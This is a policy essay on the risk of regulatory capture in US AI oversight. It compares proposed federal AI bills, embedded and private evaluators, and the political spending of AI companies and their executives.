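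These groups need money, because reading technical filings is expensive. California makes utilities pay the costs of groups that contribute substantially to a decision on prices, but the groups have to cover those costs first and wait to be repaid. Many other states fund a consumer advocate. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2014) found that regulators allowed electricity companies lower profits in states with such an advocate. States with powerful consumer movements may be more likely to create one, so the advocates may not explain the whole difference.

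AI would make this harder because the representatives would need security clearance to see details such as a model's ability to help build a biological weapon. A group that relied on money from Anthropic, or from Andreessen Horowitz on the opposing side, could also hold the public's seat while sharing its funder's view of what the rules should be. The invitation would also have to come early, unlike the civil society workshop on the EU's Code of Practice.

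An agency can also employ its own critics. The National Taxpayer Advocate works inside the IRS but sends reports to Congress without first showing them to the agency's leaders. The FDA's drug safety staff had no such protection in 2004, when one of them, David Graham, told the Senate that managers had pressed him to soften his findings about the painkiller Vioxx. His office could raise concerns about a drug already on sale, but the people who had approved the drug decided what to do. An AI regulator could let its testers publish their dissents, or require its head to answer dissents in writing before a model is released.

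### What a statute can protect

Lawyers usually call an agency independent if the president can't freely dismiss its leaders. Rachel Barkow, a law professor, argued in *Insulating Agencies* (2010) that this definition is too narrow, and that funding, staff careers, the power to publish information and enforcement by the states can matter as much.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has tested some of these ideas. Congress created it in 2010 and had the Federal Reserve pay for it, so lenders couldn't lobby for a smaller budget each year. The Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. But in 2025 the bureau's acting director, whom President Trump had chosen, told staff to stop most of their work and asked the Federal Reserve for no new money. Congress then cut the limit on the bureau's funding by almost half.

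A fixed term may not do much to protect a regulator's leaders from dismissal. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the president could dismiss the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will, and in 2025 it let Trump remove members of several commissions while they challenged their dismissals. Powers that a president doesn't control, such as a state's right to enforce the same law, are likely to last longer.

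### The three bills before Congress

The main proposals of late 2026 would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws. The table compares how they would control a model's release. Its last row is an inference from the powers each bill creates.

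| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer |
| Main control | Power to block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Penalties, emergency powers and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Who checks | Licensed private verifiers and auditors | Government, through licensing | Government evaluators inside companies |
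| If the regulator does nothing | Release goes ahead | The model stays off the market | Release probably goes ahead |

Under the MONITOR Act, a developer whose model was stuck in a queue would want the regulator to have more staff, as drug companies did in 1992. Under the other two, a developer that disliked oversight would benefit from a small, overworked agency. OpenAI's proposal for a compulsory government test before release has the same weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the testers could not block a model, and that the developer could release it if the testers missed their deadline. If the testers had enough staff for ten tests a year and companies released 25 models, 15 would go out without a completed test. An industry that wanted weak oversight could get it just by preventing any increase in the testing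 budget.

Licensing has the opposite risks. It gives the regulator the most power over a company's income, which makes the regulator more worth capturing and more useful to a president who wants to punish a company. Established developers might also come to favour slow licensing because it delays new competitors.

All three bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, a doubtful choice because the department exists partly to promote American business. A Commerce Secretary who wants American AI exports to grow will be reluctant to block an American model. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Interior Department broke up its offshore drilling agency for a similar reason after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster.

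The FRONTIER Act, as Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, depended heavily on one official. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a new under secretary, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, who would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the private verifiers. Under secretaries normally need the Senate's approval, which at least forces a public hearing about their past employers and investments. The official would have had 180 days to write each of three major sets of rules, and a new office working that fast would probably borrow much of its drafting from the companies. A LessWrong post on the July bill makes a related complaint in its title, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

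The July bill would also have exempted the verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests, according to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation. Some secrecy is necessary, but the regulator could publish a summary of each report and its reasons for accepting it. Another LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, noted that the bill did not protect whistleblowers, who are often a company's only internal critics.

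The most important change in Trahan's November revision concerns state law. The bill's June discussion draft would have displaced state laws so widely that LawAI, a legal research institute, said Congress should not pass it in that form. The July version would still have stopped states from passing new laws on developers' transparency, audits and incident reports. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised bill sets a federal floor that states can exceed. A developer that captured the federal regulator would therefore still have to deal with the governments of California, New York and Illinois.

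The June draft had one good idea about states that any of the bills could include. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) explains that state attorneys general could have received confidential safety information and enforced the federal rules themselves, so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". This resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal, with elected state officials in place of a campaign group. However, attorneys general often run for higher office, so super PACs can threaten or reward them too.

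The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act have been clearer about the regulator's powers than about how it would stay independent. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes civil penalties, emergency authority and a national minimum standard, but doesn't mention pay or funding. A Commerce Department office depends on the yearly budget unless Congress arranges otherwise. The draft's best protection against capture may be its liability rule, which would make developers responsible for their models' unintended actions against other people. Victims could sue even if the regulator had become friendly with the company, but only after being harmed.

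Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, in the middle of a presidential campaign. AI developers would have plenty of time to lobby over details and to fund candidates who want the start date moved.

### Government evaluators inside AI companies

The SAFE AI Act would put evaluators inside companies, where they could examine models before release. Developers often use their most capable models internally first, and Mehta notes that this internal use is among the least regulated parts of the industry. An evaluator who sees only the finished product may be examining it months late. In November, California also proposed independent monitors inside AI companies.

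*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) supports the idea of stationing regulators inside AI developers by pointing to banks, nuclear plants, and the weapons factories where the Pentagon places staff to watch production. But staff stationed inside a company can come to side with it. After the 2008 crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had missed so much. He found that staff were too deferential to the banks and reluctant to speak up, and one person he interviewed had seen colleagues inside a bank start to take its side within weeks. The nuclear regulator has tried to prevent this by limiting how long an inspector can stay at one plant, traditionally to seven years.

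Seven years would be far too long for an evaluator to stay with one AI developer, since evaluators may also want jobs at the companies they watch. Rotation helps less when there are so few developers, because each move takes the evaluator to another possible employer and brings one developer's secrets to a rival. Evaluators should at least answer to people who work elsewhere. One team could stay inside the company for a year and collect evidence, while a second team that has never met the company's staff decides what the evidence means. The second team would know less about the model but could ask naive questions.

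### Licensed private verifiers

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, thinks a central regulator is the wrong approach. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. Joining would be voluntary. If a developer joined and met the body's standards, nobody could sue it for harm caused by customers who misused its models.

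Ball's main argument is that rules for specific models go out of date quickly, because developers change their models almost weekly and a rule that defines an advanced model by the computing power used to train it soon covers much smaller companies. He would regulate the whole company instead and let the private bodies compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking. If one method failed, others would still be in use. Competition also offers some protection against capture, because a company that won over one body would not control the standards for the whole industry. Under a similar plan by the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the government would set the results it wanted and audit the private regulators against them.

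The FRONTIER Act borrows part of this. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank where Ball has been a fellow, explains that licensed verifiers would judge whether the largest developers' safety plans were good enough, and that auditors would check whether developers followed them. The Commerce Department would license the verifiers and step in only when a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

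One objection to letting companies choose their verifiers is that they will choose lenient ones. Suppose four of five verifiers would each find a serious fault in 30% of models, and the fifth in only 5%. If every developer hires the fifth, verifiers catch faults in 5% of models. If the government assigns verifiers at random, they catch faults in 25% on average. The gap would widen after a few years of free choice, because the strict verifiers would have become more lenient or gone out of business. Credit-rating agencies faced this pressure before 2008, when the banks selling mortgage bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated those bonds.

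Ball's plan includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, but the incentive would still be strong, since the certificate would protect a developer from lawsuits however the developer obtained it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act created a different problem by giving verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits, except for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. A careless verifier would have risked little beyond losing its licence.

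A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let companies pay their evaluators only if the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This is better than nothing, but a company could still decline to rehire an evaluator who reported a serious fault.

The best evidence for a stronger fix comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 473 factories. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

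The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment alone would have been enough. Pollution is also easy to measure again, whereas two good teams could test the same AI model and honestly disagree about how dangerous it is. But nothing about AI justifies letting developers choose their own evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, because developers currently select the outside firms that test their AI.

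Governments may soon make it routine for AI developers to hire their own safety auditors. The White House has told developers to hire external ones by 31 December 2026. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a requirement for independent testing, but the state's House has not, and the provision will lapse unless both chambers agree by 5 January (Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Once companies have worked for a few years with auditors they like, they will lobby to keep them.

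### Whether less regulation would be safer

Every design here has failed somewhere, so a sceptic could reasonably conclude that Congress should not create a strong AI agency. For example, new airlines appeared and fares fell after Congress removed the controls of Stigler's airline regulator in 1978. The government might also misuse an AI agency. The Pentagon could only keep Anthropic out of defence work, but an official with licensing powers could keep a company's newest model off the market.

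The airline case suggests a limit to this argument. Congress closed the agency that controlled fares and routes but kept the one that inspects aircraft. Passengers can compare fares, but they can't inspect an engine, and people on the ground never agreed to the risk of a crash. Most of the dangers that AI regulation is meant to address are similar, because users can't check for them and people who never agreed to the risk could be harmed. An agency that tests for catastrophic risks has much less to offer an industry than one that sets its prices, though a costly test can still keep out competitors.

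The government can penalise AI companies without a dedicated AI agency, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. A statute with written criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal might leave a company less exposed to political pressure than informal White House demands do.

An industry can also capture policy by preventing rules. In 1998, the head of the agency responsible for derivatives suggested examining the risks of those traded privately. Two years later, after heavy lobbying by banks, Congress exempted most of them from regulation. The insurer AIG sold huge amounts of protection against losses on mortgage debt in that unregulated market, and the government had to rescue the company in 2008. Carpenter calls industry influence that weakens regulation "corrosive capture."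 A proposal not to regulate therefore needs the same scrutiny as a proposal to regulate, including a check on who paid for the campaign behind it.

A company known for supporting safeguards can also ask for weak ones, as Anthropic did in its leaked draft of an AI safety bill. The draft would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The draft would also override some state laws. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports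 that Anthropic said it would revise the bill after safety advocates protested.

A reasonable argument for the high threshold is that a narrow power is harder for a government to misuse, which Anthropic has more reason than most to worry about. But if Congress passed a law with that threshold, and a dangerous model reached the market because testers could prove the risk was serious but not that it was imminent, there would be a strong case for calling the law an example of regulatory capture.

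The more harm a captured agency could do, the more the risk of capture should count against creating it. Suppose a good agency would prevent harm worth 100 at a cost of 20, while a captured one would prevent only 30 at a cost of 40. The good agency would leave the public 80 better off and the captured one would leave it 10 worse off, so creating the agency makes sense unless the chance of capture is above 89%. Now suppose the agency can also refuse licences, and a captured one would use that power to block safe competitors, costing the public another 110. The loss from capture rises to 120, and the agency is worth creating only if the chance of capture is below 40%.

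Judging by these invented numbers, limiting an agency's powers can matter as much as protecting its independence. For instance, Congress could let the regulator quickly halt a model for a short time but require it to persuade a court before extending the halt. The drawback is that every extra hearing favours the side with more lawyers, so a company's large legal staff could still wear the agency down.

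## Rules AI companies set for their own political spending

A company can restrict its own political spending, including gifts that the law allows. Microsoft has kept its money out of super PACs for years, while Meta funds several. OpenAI doesn't give to election groups, though its president does, and Anthropic gives on the condition that nobody spends its money on elections.

### Microsoft, Google and Meta

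Of these companies, Microsoft publishes the most detailed rules. According to Microsoft's *Public policy engagement*, the company doesn't donate to candidates, give to committees that exist only to influence elections, or buy election advertising. Since July 2010, six months after *Citizens United*, it has also barred trade associations from using its money for election advertising. An internal committee with members from both parties makes the day-to-day decisions, and outside lawyers review them. But the list of banned gifts doesn't mention 501(c)(4) non-profits or inaugural committees, so the company could apparently make a gift like Anthropic's.

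Microsoft also has an employee-funded committee. The company paused the committee's donations because employees objected to them. Soon afterwards, in January 2021, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, defended the committee to staff. He explained that "you have to write a check and then you're invited and participate", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft President defends controversial donations to US politicians* (2021). Kalla and Broockman found something similar when they tested whether donors get better meetings.

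Google's committee also appears to donate to gain access to politicians. A filing published by the news site NOTUS shows that on 7 March 2025, 20 months before the next election, it gave $5,000 each to the campaigns of Mike Johnson, Steve Scalise and Tom Emmer, the three most senior House Republicans. It also gave $5,000 each to a separate committee linked to Scalise and one linked to Emmer.

Google names the executives who oversee its political work. They report to the chief executive, and a board committee also has a role. Each year, Google publishes a list of the trade associations and other groups that get the most money from its US policy team. The 2025 list includes the AI Infrastructure Coalition and Access Now, the digital rights group that criticised OpenAI's lobbying in Europe. The list doesn't include amounts, so readers can't tell which of the two Google gives more money to.

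Meta's company gifts to super PACs are far larger, but it is at least clear who is responsible for them.

### OpenAI and Leading the Future

In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, OpenAI said it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and promised to be open about any change. Employees could still donate to campaigns and advise them as individuals. OpenAI also said it did not direct the super PAC Leading the Future "or have visibility into their operations".

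The statement did not mention that Chris Lehane had advised the network early on. Transformer reports that people in AI policy circles believe he also picked Josh Vlasto, one of the network's two leaders. Neither organisation denied this when asked. OpenAI says Lehane was consulted at the start but is no longer involved, and Lehane has said he dislikes some of the network's tactics.

All of this could be true even if OpenAI gave no money. But if Lehane did choose one of the network's leaders, his choice may have mattered more than a donation of a few million dollars.

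The dispute over whether OpenAI funds Build American AI, the network's non-profit, may result from loose wording. Nathan Leamer, the non-profit's director, had counted OpenAI among his funders and later told Transformer that "the corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI replied that neither it nor the Brockmans had ever donated to Build American AI. Leamer had also written that Leading the Future funds his group, so the Brockmans' money could have reached it indirectly, and he may have thought of that money as OpenAI's. If the director of an advocacy group doesn't distinguish the Brockmans' money from OpenAI's, a congressional aide probably won't either.

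*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that the company's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, showed staff OpenAI's statement before it was published. The statement said that no outside group speaks for OpenAI, and one researcher, Shantanu Jain, was pleased that colleagues could now show it to congressional staff.

Some OpenAI employees also funded the other side. Seven had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance by mid-July, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of that and another $200,000 to a super PAC supporting Alex Bores. The seven employees' gifts come to less than 1% of what the Brockmans gave Leading the Future, so they matter mainly as a public protest by people OpenAI would not want to lose.

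It is less certain that employees made Brockman stop giving. In his June message to them, he said he felt "terrible" about the distraction the network had caused. But Stan reported that Leading the Future had expected the couple's second $25 million by the end of March, so it was already late when staff confronted Lehane at a tense meeting in May. That month, Brockman also said he disagreed with some of the network's spending. Customers also applied pressure. The organisers of QuitGPT, a boycott prompted by the Brockmans' gifts, counted 700,000 pledges to cancel ChatGPT, according to Everything-PR News' *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), though some who pledged may never have cancelled.

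OpenAI has a rule against funding super PACs, but it is still involved in politics. It is reportedly backing the American Infrastructure Alliance, a new group that will work with local politicians on standards for data centres and try to prevent bans on building them, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (2026).

### Anthropic's restricted gifts

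When it gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while governments set AI policy, and that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing safeguards. It denied that the policies were for its own benefit, saying they would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. It gave another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) then said that both gifts were only for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". The February announcement had not mentioned this condition.

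As a federal contractor, Anthropic had a legal reason for the condition, but a non-profit that receives restricted money can still shift other money to elections. Suppose a non-profit has $60 million from other donors and plans to spend $40 million on education and $20 million on elections. A company then gives it $40 million for education only. The non-profit could double its education spending and leave its election spending at $20 million. Or it could use the company's money for the education it had already planned and move $40 million from the other donors to elections. Its election spending would then triple to $60 million, even though none of the company's money would go to elections.

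Tax law might stop the non-profit before it got that far, because campaigning can't be a 501(c)(4)'s primary activity. If "primary" means more than half of its spending, the group could spend up to $50 million of its $100 million on elections. Without the company's gift, it could have spent at most $30 million. So a gift for education can also raise the amount a group may lawfully spend on campaigns.

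Public First Action's figures don't show which of these happened. It had sent about $24 million to its super PACs by early November, including nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy between April and June, according to Axios. If its announced total is right, other donors had given it roughly $60 million by June, enough to cover all of these transfers. But those donors might have insisted on more education work if Anthropic had not been paying for it.

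Anthropic could reduce the problem by requiring Public First Action to keep spending as much of its other money on education as it did before the gift. The US government sets similar conditions when it gives states money for schools, because a state could otherwise cut its own school budget. A simpler condition would bar Public First Action from funding super PACs at all, but the group might then refuse the money.

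### Executives' personal gifts

Anthropic's condition doesn't apply to the money that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and five others at the company gave to Public First PAC, which can spend it on elections. If Brockman's gift reflects on OpenAI, Amodei's reflects on Anthropic too, since both men help run companies whose regulation is at stake. Amodei gave $1 million, much less than the Brockmans' $25 million, but his gift is more closely linked to company policy because it went to an affiliate of the group that Anthropic itself was funding.

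Other gifts are harder to interpret. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, and $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026) points out that Brown had not previously given to Republicans and that Anthropic was trying to improve its relations with the Trump administration at the time. Brown's politics may also have changed. Blackburn proposed the amendment that removed the ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, so a donor who cared about AI safety could have had a reason to support her.

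A company can't easily forbid its employees' personal political donations. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California, where state law bars employers from making rules that control their employees' political activity. Restricting what the company itself contributes would be safer. For example, OpenAI could bar its policy staff from advising any political group that its executives fund. That rule would have prevented Lehane's involvement in Leading the Future and left Brockman free to donate.

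A board can also ask executives to tell it about large political gifts in advance. Bruce Freed, president of the Center for Political Accountability, which promotes disclosure of corporate political spending, told Fearn that such gifts "can pose a serious risk to a company" and that boards should consider the effect on the company's reputation. Advance notice would at least have given OpenAI's directors a chance to object before the network attacked its first candidate.

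### Boards and trustees

Many large companies have a board committee that approves political budgets or reviews them each year. Neither OpenAI's statement nor Anthropic's two announcements say who approves political spending. Both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must consider more than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, says that Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

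This duty gives directors a lot of freedom. They could defend a donation to a group that wants strict AI laws as good for humanity, or one to a group that wants light laws as good for innovation and shareholders. Under Delaware law, a court will normally accept an informed decision by directors with no personal stake in it, and members of the public can't sue to enforce the duty.

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. The trustees could appoint directors who would insist on approving political gifts, but that is a slow way to influence one donation. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The founders include Amodei and Brown, so two people whose personal gifts a board might want to question also share control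 of the company.

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. As a charity, the Foundation may not support or oppose candidates, but this ban doesn't apply to the company it controls. When OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, almost the same people sat on both boards, so the Foundation was unlikely to be a tough critic of the company. OpenAI also agreed with state officials that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety questions. It isn't clear whether lobbying against a safety law would count as a safety question.

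### Shareholders and stock market listing

In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court suggested that shareholders who disliked a company's political spending could correct it "through the procedures of corporate democracy". For example, shareholders in a listed company can propose that it publish its political donations. The votes are usually advisory, but directors tend not to ignore a large vote in favor.

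At most of these companies, outside shareholders can't pass a proposal that the founders oppose. When Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026), its founders kept a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, enough to defeat a proposal that every other shareholder supports. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, as Google's two founders do at its parent company. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder.

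Listing on a stock exchange doesn't require a company to publish its political donations. Since 2015, Congress has repeatedly used spending bills to stop the SEC from requiring this. Listed companies must disclose what matters to investors, but a large donation can still be too small to qualify. Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million, which is about 0.24% of its revenue between July and September alone ($16.8 billion, by Mowshowitz's figures) and too little to matter much to its accounts.

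Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that its views on AI safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement or worse treatment in government contracts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026). Hard Reset's *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would probably keep contributing to political organisations. Investors have no right to a list of those contributions.

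Shareholders can sue more easily once a company is listed on a stock exchange. To argue that an unlisted Delaware public benefit corporation has failed to balance its duties, they must own at least 2% of its shares, which would be $20 billion of shares in a company worth $1 trillion. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough. They would probably still lose a case about a single donation, but they might obtain documents showing who approved it.

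The best-known scorecard for political disclosure is the CPA-Zicklin Index, which Freed's group produces with a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. It scores large listed companies on whether they publish their political spending, explain who decides on it and have their board oversee it. A company can spend $100 million on elections and still score well if it is open about the spending. The index doesn't count executives' personal gifts, so the Brockmans' $25 million would not affect OpenAI's score even if the company were listed.

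### Whether to leave the field to opponents

Anthropic defends its political donations mainly by arguing that its opponents were already spending heavily. Grossman and Helpman's model partly supports this argument, since a rival's offer of contributions can keep a strict rule in place. If companies that want safeguards refuse to spend while the others keep spending, legislators hear from only one side.

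By June, most of Public First Action's money had come from donors other than Anthropic, so it could have campaigned without Anthropic. But some of those donors may have given because Anthropic gave first.

Anthropic's condition also weakens the argument. If the gifts paid only for education that would not otherwise have happened, they did little to counter Leading the Future's spending on candidates. They could counter that spending only by freeing other donors' money for elections, which would make the condition look less meaningful. The gifts could more directly counter policy advertising, such as the $10 million campaign for federal preemption.

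Leading the Future's donors can use the same argument, so each side's spending could become a reason for the other to spend more. That didn't visibly happen in 2026. Andreessen and Horowitz made their second gifts the day before Anthropic announced its first, and their super PAC took in only about $300,000 between April and June. Either Anthropic's money didn't prompt them to give more or they thought they already had enough.

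Microsoft's example suggests that a company can stay out of super PACs and keep its political influence, since it still lobbies and its employees' committee still donates. A smaller company with fewer lobbyists and government customers might find this harder. A developer that says it gives only because its opponents do could support a legal cap on everyone's gifts, including its executives'. Leading the Future relies on four very large donors, so a cap would probably reduce its funding more than Public First's, and a company could support one for that reason alone.
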